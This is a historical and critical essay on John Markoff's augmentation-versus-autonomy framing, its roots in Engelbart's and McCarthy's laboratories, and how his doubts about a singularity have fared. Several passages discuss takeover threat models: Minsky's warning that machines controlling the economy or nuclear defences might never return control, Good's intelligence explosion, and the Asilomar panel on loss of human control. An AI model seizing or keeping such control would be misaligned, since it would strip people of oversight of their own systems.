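McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford may also have helped to produce the personal computer. In *The Dream of a Lifetime* (2005), a review for MIT Technology Review of Markoff's earlier book on the personal computer's origins, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy argued that the time-shared systems at Stanford's laboratory and similar places underpin personal computing as much as Engelbart's work does. He pointed out that modern PCs run many programs at once and manage memory in ways that engineers first worked out for shared machines. Joy had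 learned computing on such a system at Michigan, so he may have been partial to them, but the technical point is sound. Markoff's remark that McCarthy's laboratory produced no single dramatic breakthrough may be true, but it leaves out this contribution.

### How far apart were they?

There is real evidence of separation. According to Barnes, when Engelbart looked for an established discipline to base his framework on, people in artificial intelligence weren't interested. Neither were people in documentation, the field concerned with organizing records. Earlier, engineers at Berkeley had told him that his idea of letting people interact directly with a computer would never work. One of the men who interviewed him for his job at SRI advised him not to tell anyone else about it, because it would "sound too crazy". Rheingold reports that the wider computing community did not respond at all to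 his published framework. Most of the profession therefore ignored or resisted interactive computing, which McCarthy and Engelbart both supported.

In the slides for his talk *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, Markoff also quotes McCarthy's statement that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener founded. Markoff ends the slides with Wiener's warning that we can be humble and live a good life with the aid of machines, "or we can be arrogant and die". Beside that warning, McCarthy's words can look like a rejection of Wiener's ethics.

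McCarthy gave other reasons. The statement comes from his review of a book of essays on the field (McCarthy, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*). He says there that he thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and that he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. (In analog feedback, a device continuously corrects itself by measuring how far it is from its target, roughly as a thermostat does.) He adds that his own group thought the key to AI was programming computers, while Wiener and Ashby had not thought in those terms. None of these reasons concerns whether machines should replace people. The review is also a late recollection. Markoff's slide dates it to 1996, but McCarthy had a draft by July 1988, judging by the computer file of McCarthy (1988), *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*.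 Even the draft came more than thirty years after he chose the name.

Money and people connected the two camps throughout. Around 1960 Licklider complained that the armed forces were building huge command systems without paying for the science behind them. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered to create an office to fund that science if he would run it. In the same review McCarthy gives Licklider much of the credit for the funding American AI then received. Licklider also supported Engelbart, as did Robert Taylor, who provided some of Engelbart's earliest funding while at NASA. The time-sharing that McCarthy had championed gave Engelbart's group some of the basic tools it needed.

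SRI housed both the robot Shakey and Engelbart's laboratory, so Bill Duvall could change sides without leaving the institute. The documents also make Terry Winograd's later move from AI to HCI look less abrupt. McCarthy's 1973 proposal budgeted about three months a year for Winograd, then at an AI laboratory, to work on home terminals, with the aim of making computers useful to non-programmers.

### Two stories about Minsky

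People who tell the story of the rivalry often repeat an exchange in which Minsky says that he and his colleagues will make machines intelligent and even conscious. Engelbart replies by asking what they will do for the people if they are going to do all that for the machines. Kevin Kelly printed it in *Out of Control* (1994) as a story usually told by engineers who want to make computers friendlier. It is good evidence of how those engineers saw Minsky but poor evidence that the conversation took place, since it reached print decades after the event and had been passed on by word of mouth.

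The other story, Minsky's remark that machines might keep us as pets, can be traced to Darrach, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. In context the remark is a warning, though quoted alone it makes him sound pleased at the prospect. Minsky said that if computers ever got control of the economy or of nuclear defences, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He then added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He also told Darrach that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon that this was very dangerous.

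Minsky may not have said it in those words. In the same article, Darrach quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. According to Daniel Crevier's history of the field, *AI* (1993), Minsky later maintained that he had been misquoted. His complaint was about the forecast, but it casts some doubt on everything else Darrach attributed to him.

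Other details in Darrach's article also give reason for caution. He calls the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He describes Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, glancing into rooms and pausing for five seconds to assess a problem. In Markoff's account, such pauses lasted minutes. Darrach also wrote that Shakey, with suitable equipment and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth.

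If the journalist's quotations are reliable, the more troubling one comes from Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory. Quillian hoped that people and machines could collaborate, but said that if he had to choose, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. This is the kind of difference in values Markoff describes, although one researcher's answer to a journalist isn't enough to show what a whole field believed.

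### Competition for money and talent

Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher and historian of computing who knew both fields, explained the separation between AI and HCI differently. He argued in *AI and HCI* (2009) that AI researchers pursued ambitious long-term goals that required expensive systems, while HCI researchers made quicker improvements to equipment that many people already used. The fields therefore had different priorities and measures of success. They also competed for resources, and HCI tended to flourish during "AI winters", when disappointed sponsors cut AI's funding.

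In *Shifting Viewpoints* (2006), Winograd emphasized method. He contrasted a "rationalistic" approach, in which researchers try to capture thought and action in formal models, with a "design" approach, in which they start with how people interact with the things around them, build something, and see how people use it.

The records fit this account better than one of a quarrel over whether people should be replaced. It explains how two groups could share a patron and even a building yet have little to do with each other, since groups that share a source of money can also compete for it. Even Minsky's reported complaint about Engelbart's glorified word processor was that it wasted research dollars. In 1970 McCarthy complained that it was very difficult to get support for generally useful computer services unless somebody could make a profit from them or claim that disaster would follow without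 them. The Pentagon was the main supporter of his AI research, but he sought support for his home terminals from a civilian agency. Sponsors' priorities may have done as much as his own to make him known for AI rather than for work like the home terminals.

Method also explains much of the difference between the two sides. Engelbart treated the trained person as part of the system, so he could only find out whether it worked by having people use it. The founders of AI wanted to show that a machine could simulate intelligence, which they could test without users. But the methods varied more by project than by laboratory. McCarthy was at the centre of the AI camp, yet his proposal for home terminals followed Winograd's design approach. He planned to put screens in people's homes and on the Stanford campus, measure how much people used each service and ask them what they thought.

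Grudin's explanation also makes it easier to see that HCI had ancestors besides Engelbart. Engelbart noted in 1962 that engineers had been talking about the "man-machine interface" for some years. Licklider's paper appeared in a journal of human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who operate it. Much of HCI grew out of that work, which often aimed to reduce operators' mistakes and had little to do with extending anyone's intellect.

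Competition can't explain why Engelbart chose his goal. As Rheingold tells it, in December 1950 Engelbart, aged 25 and newly engaged, calculated that he had about five and a half million working minutes left and began looking for the way to use them that would do the most for mankind. He had no research field to defend or grant to win at the time. His values shaped his career and attracted people to his laboratory, and Markoff is right to take them seriously. But Markoff is wrong to attribute opposite values to the AI laboratory, whose director wanted thinking machines and also wanted a teenager with a terminal to be able to compete with *The New Yorker*.

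## How far did the framing shape the technology journalism of the 2010s?

Many technology writers of the 2010s shared Markoff's preference for machines that help people over machines that replace them. Few told the story of two rival laboratories, and most retellings trace back to Markoff. He hadn't always told it as a rivalry. Ten years before *Machines of Loving Grace*, he credited both laboratories with the same invention.

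### How the laboratories became rivals

The earlier book, *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), is about how the counterculture of the 1960s shaped the personal computer. In an online discussion hosted by Royaltey (2005), *John Markoff, WHAT THE DORMOUSE SAID*, Markoff explained that he had chosen three people, each to represent one thread of the story. Myron Stolaroff, an engineer, ran a research group that gave LSD to almost 400 people, including Engelbart, to see whether it made them more creative. Fred Moore, an antiwar activist, co-founded the Homebrew Computer Club, whose hobbyists went on to start much of the personal computer industry. Engelbart, whom Markoff called "the Moses of modern computing", represented augmentation.

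McCarthy came up in that discussion as a pioneer of time-sharing. When the Homebrew club started in 1975, he offered it his laboratory for a meeting, then advertised in its newsletter for people to join a time-shared computing club instead. Markoff told this as a joke about a man who couldn't see past his own idea, and it had nothing to do with replacing people.

Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, argued in its review that Markoff's earlier book was really about how the two laboratories had influenced the personal computer, with rather less on McCarthy's. The Laboratorium's blog post *What the Dormouse Said* (2006) questioned whether Engelbart's group and the hobbyists had driven the invention at all. These readers were arguing about how much credit Markoff's characters deserved for the personal computer, rather than setting one laboratory against the other.

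By February 2011 Markoff was presenting the laboratories as opponents. His *Times* essay was prompted by a televised match on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* between two champions and Watson, a question-answering system that IBM ran on 90 servers. History of Information's *IBM's Watson Question Answering System Defeats Humans at Jeopardy!* reprints a long extract from the essay. Markoff acknowledged that economic growth had so far created more jobs than automation destroyed, but pointed out that this was before machines began to understand language. He thought systems like Watson might replace hundreds of thousands of well-paying jobs, and asked readers to consider how quickly cash machines had displaced bank tellers.

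But a few years later Markoff told Van Nuys that the number of tellers had stayed flat, and he used the same cash machines as evidence against mass unemployment.

The essay already contained the appeal to designers, quoting Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who said that they should think more about these issues. The website Big Think published a short summary, *A.I. Versus I.A*, which put Markoff's contrast in the headline and the quiz show further down. When Watson won, Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* that the humans had "surrendered meekly". A match between people and a machine suited his theme well, although IBM had arranged it partly as publicity.

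In early March he published his article on e-discovery, "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". It opens with five television studios that spent more than $2.2 million in 1978 examining six million documents for an antitrust case. In January 2011 a firm in Palo Alto helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. The cost per document had fallen from about 37 cents to less than 7, even before allowing for inflation. Recht (2011), in *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost*, picked out the article's most alarming estimate, that one lawyer could now do work that had once required 500, and that the newest software could halve the number again.

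Specialists were less impressed. In Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman replied that techniques had improved gradually over decades, without a recent breakthrough, as computers became cheaper and more records became digital. He blamed young lawyers' troubles mainly on the recession, and then on law schools that recruited too many students. Dorf's *Robots Versus Aliens* (2011) pointed out that cost-conscious clients had already pushed firms to outsource much of this work.

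Liberman also thought that combining software with human judgement would be the most reliable way to review one kind of legal document. Dave Lewis, a reader who knew the field, replied that such combinations were rapidly becoming the norm. So the software that was replacing lawyers in Markoff's headline was also a tool that the lawyers who still had the work used alongside their own judgement. This is Markoff's paradox, and it was visible in the comments on his article four years before his book.

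### "Just in time"

Markoff believed that these articles had helped to start the new public debate about automation. He told Bishop that he'd had his "hair on fire" for a long time and had expected a "jobpocalypse". But he also reported other views. In January 2013 he asked people at a robotics trade show about the fear that robots would cause unemployment. Payne (2013), in *John Markoff distills views regarding robots causing unemployment*, noted his one-word summary of their response, "Fiddlesticks!"

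At about that time, a conversation with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics, changed Markoff's mind. In *The Next Wave*, an interview for Edge, Markoff (2015) recalled "ranting" at a dinner about what factory robots would do to China. Kahneman told him that he didn't get it, and that in China "the robots are going to come just in time". Kahneman reasoned that China's workforce was going to shrink after decades of the one-child policy, so robots would fill jobs left vacant by retiring workers.

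Markoff soon extended the argument to Japan, Korea and Europe. In the slides for his talk on autonomy, "Hair on fire" comes just before "Demography trumps technology". He also became more critical of the evidence for a jobs crisis. Several books had contrasted Kodak, which once had 140,000 workers, with Instagram, a photo-sharing service built by 13 programmers. Markoff objected that bad strategy had ruined Kodak, since its competitor Fuji survived the same change in technology. He added that Instagram couldn't have existed without the modern Internet, which he thought had created at least 2.5 million jobs.

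Kahneman's argument applies much better to China than to the people Markoff had first worried about, because a shortage of factory workers in Guangdong doesn't help a paralegal in Chicago. Markoff often sounded like an optimist, but he had moved from alarm to uncertainty. When someone in the Seattle audience asked where replacement jobs would come from in countries whose populations were still growing, he admitted he had no good answer. In 2016 he told Robohub that tax policy and demography made the effects of automation very hard to isolate, and that he felt he knew less than when he started.

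Markoff wrote the book while this change was under way. He told Whitman College in 2015 that his view on the need for care robots had changed, "even more since I finished my book". In *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, Perkowitz (2016) reports that the book calls the prospect of machines tending the elderly "disturbing" and proposes using augmentation to help human carers. By the time Markoff spoke to Van Nuys, he was hoping for a machine that could look after his own father-in-law. He had drawn a clear answer about care for the elderly from the split between augmentation and autonomy, but he seems to have dropped that answer once he thought there might not be enough carers.

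### Four other books

The technology journalist Clive Thompson was more cheerful than Markoff in *Smarter Than You Think: How Technology Is Changing Our Minds for the Better* (2013). As Isaacson describes in *Book Review*, the book opens with the world chess champion Garry Kasparov losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, then turns to the teams of people and computers that Kasparov tried afterwards. Thompson shared Markoff's enthusiasm for people and machines working together. But he was mostly interested in what happens to the people who use such tools, so his argument didn't depend on what the tools' designers had believed about humanity.

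Walter Isaacson's history of computing, *The Innovators* (2014), gives the account closest to Markoff's, and EDSITEment's *The Partnership* (2018) reproduces that part of the book. Isaacson starts with Licklider's idea of symbiosis, says that Engelbart made it approachable, and quotes the Richard Brautigan poem from which Markoff took his title. He then says that the teams behind Deep Blue and Watson adopted the same approach, whereas Markoff had used Watson to introduce the threat of machines replacing people.

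Markoff based his choice on a contest in which the machine beat two people and on the telephone jobs it might take next, while Isaacson based his on how its builders meant people to work with it. If two well-informed writers can put the same machine on opposite sides, the distinction between augmentation and autonomy is a poor way to classify machines.

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr worried about how automation affects people who keep their jobs. The title alludes to airliner cockpits full of screens, and Carr argued that pilots who rely on automatic systems get worse at flying by hand. He also worried about architects who design on computers, which is awkward for Engelbart's argument because his main example of augmentation was an architect at a screen. Carr wanted engineers to design automation around human beings, so he and Markoff preferred much the same machines, but Carr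 thought a tool could damage its user's skills even when the user stayed in charge. Markoff had noticed this with satellite navigation but didn't make it central to his argument.

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, published *Our Robots, Ourselves* in October 2015, two months after Markoff's book. He had worked with undersea robots, and he drew on their history and on aviation, warfare and spaceflight to argue that full autonomy is a myth. In his account, people plan the missions of supposedly autonomous machines, interpret what the machines find and step in when something goes wrong. Like Markoff, Mindell wanted people to stay involved, but he rejected the idea of two separate kinds of machine. Markoff's own example of the Predator drone and its large human crew arguably fits Mindell's view better than Markoff's.

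### A slogan for companies

Companies liked the idea too. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said she preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in January 2017 the company published principles stating that the purpose of its AI was to augment human intelligence. *Cognitive collaboration*, from the consultancy Deloitte, called intelligence augmentation "long overdue for a comeback" and defined its goal as machines that help people think better.

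IBM had an obvious commercial reason to talk this way. Workers are more likely to accept a system that their employer introduces as an assistant, and managers who want to avoid a fight with their staff are more likely to buy it. The slogan may also accurately describe what the software does for the person using it, but it leaves out colleagues whom the employer may no longer need. Companies used the phrase and Markoff used the idea, but this doesn't show that he influenced them, because both could draw on writings by Engelbart and Licklider that were more than fifty years old.

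### What the reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly liked *Machines of Loving Grace*, though they disagreed about its emphasis on people. Inside Higher Ed praised Markoff for showing that technology comes from the choices of small groups and is neither inevitable nor the work of a lone genius. Kirkus Reviews found the book well researched but "jargon-heavy" and too focused on individual innovators. It also complained that Markoff acknowledged that profound job losses were likely but didn't fully explore the issue. Perkowitz, a physicist, reviewed the book together with one on the singularity by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, and thought Markoff's had less scientific detail but told a richer story about the people. Robohub called Markoff a good storyteller but found the historical part slow.

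The contrast between AI and IA was easy to remember and apply. The reviewer for Inside Higher Ed used it to sort educational technology into products that replace teachers to reach more students and products that strengthen the relationship between teacher and student. Perkowitz used it to suggest that keeping people driving, with help from smart sensors, might be better than driverless cars.

The history behind the framing was less memorable than the framing itself, or at least less necessary. In her favourable review, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Novash (2015) placed the augmentation group at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which was McCarthy's. She also described the builders of the robot Shakey as wanting to help people by taking over burdensome tasks. Her review still makes sense, because whether machines should help or replace us doesn't depend on who worked where.

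*GRACE_MACHINES* (2017), one reader's notes on Markoff's book, calls it good but not great and asks whether Markoff was reporting events, celebrating them or arguing for an approach. It also objects that McCarthy is a poor symbol for the AI that had started to succeed. McCarthy favoured explicit algorithms, while the systems that recognized speech and drove cars in the 2010s relied on learning from data. The book describes this change in method, but it still uses McCarthy to represent AI, even though his approach had lost out within the field by 2015.

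### Why the plot suited a reporter

Markoff told Bishop that the book was largely a collection of connected stories about people who design systems. This gave him characters he could interview, whereas a fall in the price of sensors is hard to tell as a story. The two laboratories, which were about the same distance from the Stanford campus, gave him a conflict. Duvall illustrated the whole argument when he left one team to join another down the hall.

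The plot also let readers take sides without requiring Markoff to predict anything. He had read widely in the economics of automation and concluded that "nobody has a clue" whether it would create or destroy jobs overall. In his *Pacific Standard* essay, he called this a "Rashomon moment", after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Whichever forecast is right, it is worth asking whether engineers ought to design systems that replace people, and a reporter can ask this without knowing which one is.

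This approach gave employers little attention. Parramore (2013), in *Obsolete Humans?*, reported the economist William Lazonick's view that corporate executives destroy jobs and robots get the blame. One can see the omission without going as far as Lazonick. The engineers who wrote e-discovery software didn't decide how many lawyers a firm would keep, and they didn't control the recession or clients' demand for cheaper work. A story about what happened to paralegals might have done better to focus on a law firm's partners than on the programmers, though it would probably have been less interesting.

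Journalism about job loss could include some of what Markoff left out. Slate's *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (2011) covered legal software six months after his article. Its headline was about how automation could kill lawyers and why that would be good for everyone else. It asked readers to imagine running a small company and having to hire an expensive law firm because a rival had sued them over a patent. Slate therefore considered clients and prices, and who gains as well as who loses. Such journalism has its own weakness, a long record of false alarms. The New York Review of Books recalled that in 1935 President Roosevelt warned that the economy might never reabsorb the workers machines had displaced. Unemployment fell from nearly 24 per cent in 1932 to less than 5 per cent a decade later.

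Writers on superintelligence asked readers to judge a prediction. In January 2015, seven months before it printed Markoff's excerpt, *Harper's* published *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Frank, 2015), a report from among the "apocalyptic libertarians" of Silicon Valley. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), another magazine article, sorts its characters by whether they expect the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030, does not. Waiting will settle their bet, but it will not settle whether an engineer was right to design people out of a system.

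### Two ideas with different reach

A preference for augmentation was common in the 2010s. Thompson, Isaacson, Carr and Mindell all held some version of it, as did IBM and Deloitte, at least in public. The agreement among the writers is a little less impressive than it looks, because some of them were promoting each other's work. Isaacson praised Thompson's book in the *Times* and endorsed Markoff's in a blurb quoted by the bookshop Nightbird Books. Four books and a few articles also can't show how often the idea came up in everyday reporting. But the writers arrived at it through chess, the history of computing, aviation and undersea exploration, so it clearly didn't depend on Markoff's story.

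The story of two laboratories was much rarer. It appears in Markoff's book, essays and interviews, and in reviews and summaries of them. Markoff also wrote the 2024 retelling in a management consultancy's magazine. Even reviewers who liked the story didn't necessarily treat it as the book's main subject. Inside Higher Ed, for example, listed *Machines of Loving Grace* with other books published the same year about technology replacing human workers, next to Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*.

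Other writers could choose different people to represent two contrasting visions. In the academic article *Competing Visions for AI*, Schwartz (2018) used Alan Turing to represent the machine that imitates a person and Licklider to represent the machine that works with one, neither of whom ran a laboratory at Stanford.

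## How did Markoff answer fears of a singularity, and how have his reasons fared?

Markoff shared the worry about machines that make their own decisions, but he didn't believe that a singularity was close or that anyone would soon build general AI, a system that can do nearly any mental task a person can. When Zicari asked him in August 2016 about Elon Musk's suggestion that AI might need regulation, he replied that autonomy raised real safety concerns and that regulation was an obvious response. He rejected only the claim that machines might be on the verge of a sudden advance. He also took existential threats seriously, but told Bishop that he would pick genetic engineering if he had to choose one, because new tools were about to make it easy to alter genes that people pass on to their children.

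More than ten years later, Markoff's warning about autonomy has held up well, but most of his reasons for thinking that powerful AI was far away have not.

Markoff gave the singularity little space in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Perkowitz found it "only as a small part of a larger narrative". Markoff was probably working on the book before the public alarm began. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in 2012–13, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. It is unclear when he finished the manuscript and how far he could have taken Bostrom into account.

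One passage in the *Harper's* excerpt looks out of date. Markoff named the Singularity Institute as an organization that celebrated the trend towards designing people out of systems. By 2015 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Goertzel (2015) notes, and its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the people most afraid of superintelligence. Markoff may have been thinking of Singularity University, a separate and much more optimistic organization. He gave most of his detailed answers to fears of a singularity in articles and interviews from May 2015 onwards.

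### The Asilomar meeting

Markoff had first reported on these fears in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had asked a panel of leading researchers to consider where the field was heading. That February, 19 of them met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Sebastian Thrun, who later started Google's self-driving car project, among the attendees. Markoff told Robohub that Horvitz wanted to respond to Bill Joy, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that AI and robotics might threaten human survival.

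Markoff's article about the meeting, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), ran on the front page of The New York Times. He began with a robot that could open doors and plug itself in to recharge, went on to computer viruses that no one could stop, and described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed". Further down, he reported that they generally discounted the idea of a highly centralized superintelligence. They worried more about lost jobs, criminals using synthetic speech to pass as human, and robots that could kill autonomously, which they thought already existed or soon would.

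The panel's account is calmer than Markoff's opening. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about a singularity, large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems, and an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this last idea in 1965, and it is the runaway self-improvement that Hawking later feared. According to Horvitz and Selman, AI scientists openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing, and the group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Even so, the panel saw value in research on verifying what complex systems will do and on letting people and machines pass control back and forth smoothly.

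The panel wasn't unanimous. A computer scientist who knew several of its members complained in a 2009 blog post, *The Singularity*, that Markoff's article read a bit like bad science fiction. But one of those members, David McAllester, told the blogger that the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

Robohub later asked Markoff to reconcile the 2009 headline with a much more reassuring one from 2015. He answered that in 2009 he had been "a messenger". That is a fair answer about the headline, but he sounded more alarmed than the people whose views he was reporting.

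In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the project of that name, a century-long series of studies of AI's effects, back to the panel. Bart Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, came to see the risks differently. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the meeting, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He now saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

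Markoff wrote about worried scientists in 2009, when most scientists weren't very worried. By the time he told his readers to relax in 2015, more scientists were starting to worry, but many others still agreed with him. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) found leading AI researchers who dismissed Bostrom's fears, and Perkowitz quotes Horvitz as saying that losing control of the technology "isn't going to happen".

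### Robots and doors

In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) answered the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates by pointing to a robot contest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had created its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when workers had to flee the plant before they could shut it down completely. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Markoff thought a person would probably need less than ten minutes. None of the robots was fully autonomous, and people guided them over wireless links. DARPA deliberately degraded these links, partly to imitate a disaster, which also gave an edge to robots that could do more by themselves.

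The finals that June supported his view. Markoff (2015) reported in *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* that seven and a half hours passed before the first robot completed the course. Robots collapsed through doorways and tumbled backwards off short staircases, and many stood still for minutes at a time waiting for a better connection to their operators. A South Korean team won with a machine that could kneel down and roll on wheels. Markoff added in *The Next Wave* that most of the robots had failed at the door, and he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks advising anyone worried about the Terminator to keep the door closed.

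This was accurate reporting on robots but weak evidence about AI, for two reasons that appear in Markoff's own article. The first was the history of an earlier DARPA contest, for driverless vehicles. In 2004 none of them got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course, but a year later Thrun's team from Stanford won the $2 million prize, so failure in one year's contest had been a poor guide to the next. The second was an old observation among AI researchers that what people find easiest, such as taking a coin out of a pocket, is hardest for machines. If that is right, a robot's trouble with a door shows very little about how soon a computer will manage the things people find hard.

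Markoff also concluded from the contest that slow progress was leading roboticists to give up on complete autonomy and plan for teams of people and machines. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, told him that without a person the robots "could hardly do anything at all". This is a good reason to keep people involved, but only while robots perform so poorly on their own.

Robots have improved a great deal. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, in a proof of concept. The same month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models by having them control a simulated humanoid. The best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Markoff wrote in June 2015 that robots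 were decades away from what they do in films, and he could still be right.

### The price of a transistor

Markoff's most technical reason concerned Moore's Law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Ray Kurzweil and others had based their forecasts on this kind of acceleration. In *The Next Wave*, Markoff said he had suddenly discovered that the acceleration was over, at least for the time being, because the price of each transistor had stopped falling about two years before. He concluded that 2045 would look more like 2015 than people thought. In April 2016, he called the notion of a singularity "predicated on Moore's Law" in *When Is the Singularity?* and pointed out that transistors would soon be only handfuls of atoms across (Markoff, 2016).

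A lot depends on whether the doubling continues. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two years, then after 15 doublings it will buy 32,768 times as much in 2045 as it did in 2015. If the price of computing stays the same, it will buy no more. Kurzweil replied that some other technology would replace silicon, and Markoff acknowledged that he might be right.

But the computing behind an AI system also depends on how much its makers will spend and how well their chips suit the work. Since Google's cat-recognizing system of 2012, companies have bought specialized chips in enormous numbers. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the construction of data centres was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Money could make up for the gains that cheaper transistors no longer supplied. It can't do so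 for ever, so the limit Markoff described may exist but matter later than he expected.

Markoff was also wrong that every version of the idea rests on Moore's Law. Good's intelligence explosion, which he had explained to his readers in 2009, needs only a machine that can improve on its own design, and a better design might get more out of the same chips. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book on superintelligence, Bostrom warned readers that the book wasn't about "exponential growth" or "the singularity". If chip prices stopped falling, superintelligence could arrive later, but it wouldn't be any safer.

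### Seeing without thinking

Markoff's best reason was that machines had improved dramatically at perception, such as recognizing objects and speech, but there had been no breakthroughs in what he called cognition, meaning planning and reasoning. Pratt told him the same about cognition.

The evidence in 2015 supported Markoff. He had visited the Allen Institute, where researchers were building programs to take school tests. He told Van Nuys that one program could answer the geometry questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, about as well as an average 11th-grader. But 40 or 50 per cent of the questions in tests for ten-year-olds included a picture, and he told Bishop that the programs had trouble recognizing the arrows in a diagram.

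Selman and Markoff agreed that machine perception now worked. Selman took this as a sign that the whole field was speeding up, while Markoff thought that reasoning would need its own breakthrough, which nobody had made.

An early test came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Markoff attributed the victory to advances in pattern recognition, but that was only part of the explanation. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, but it also searched through possible continuations before choosing one, which is a kind of planning, though limited to the game.

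The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to attribute to perception. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

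In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 of its agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

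Markoff usually said only that machines didn't think "in a human sense", which is still defensible. In his 2015 Edge essay, he expected AI to imitate much of what people do intellectually before long. But he also predicted that progress would be slow because machines didn't think, and that prediction was badly wrong. In 11 years machines went from average schoolroom geometry to solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

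Markoff had also argued in *When Is the Singularity?* that computers had no good model of intelligence to simulate, because biologists didn't fully understand how it works in the brain. They still don't, but this mattered less than he expected because engineers could train systems on vast amounts of data without a theory of the brain.

Markoff also didn't foresee which product would catch on. He told Zicari that if he had to bet on one information technology, it would be augmented reality, in which computer images appear over the user's view of the world. Chatbots reached a mass audience first. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

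### A long record of broken promises

Markoff thought AI's long history of overpromising should count against the latest forecasts. One of his examples was McCarthy's ten-year forecast to the Pentagon. Another was a 1958 report in his own newspaper that the Navy planned to build a thinking machine in about a year, for roughly $100,000, using the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks. In Britain, the government cut off funding after the Lighthill report of the early 1970s assessed AI researchers' claims. Markoff told Robohub that this had made the young Geoffrey Hinton, later a key figure in neural networks, an outcast.

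Markoff liked an old joke about a man who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. He credited it to Douglas Hofstadter when speaking to Robohub and to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus when speaking to Van Nuys. The comparison holds only if AI's methods are bound to reach a limit, which was the point in dispute.

Rosenblatt is also an awkward example for Markoff's side. As Markoff explained in *The Next Wave*, deep learning, which had produced all the progress he admired, is a modern form of the neural network. The Navy's forecast for Rosenblatt's neural network was wrong by more than half a century, but the technology was promising.

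A history of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but it can't show when the failures will stop. Markoff had noticed that they might be stopping. He told PBS News Hour in September 2015 that AI technologies that had over-promised in the past "are working now". The history is also a better reason to doubt researchers who promise results to win grants than to doubt someone like Hawking, who was giving a warning and not asking the Pentagon for money.

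Some of the dates that Markoff doubted haven't passed yet. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the singularity in 1993, expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030. McAllester's couple of decades end in 2029, and Kurzweil's date is 2045.

### Machines that design machines

Markoff told Bishop that machines were not designing themselves and were not going to "in our lifetime". He wanted designers to accept responsibility for what they built, and the claim about present machines was enough to support that. He was 65 when he added the forecast, so it didn't have to hold for ever, but it looks unlikely to hold for the lifetime he specified.

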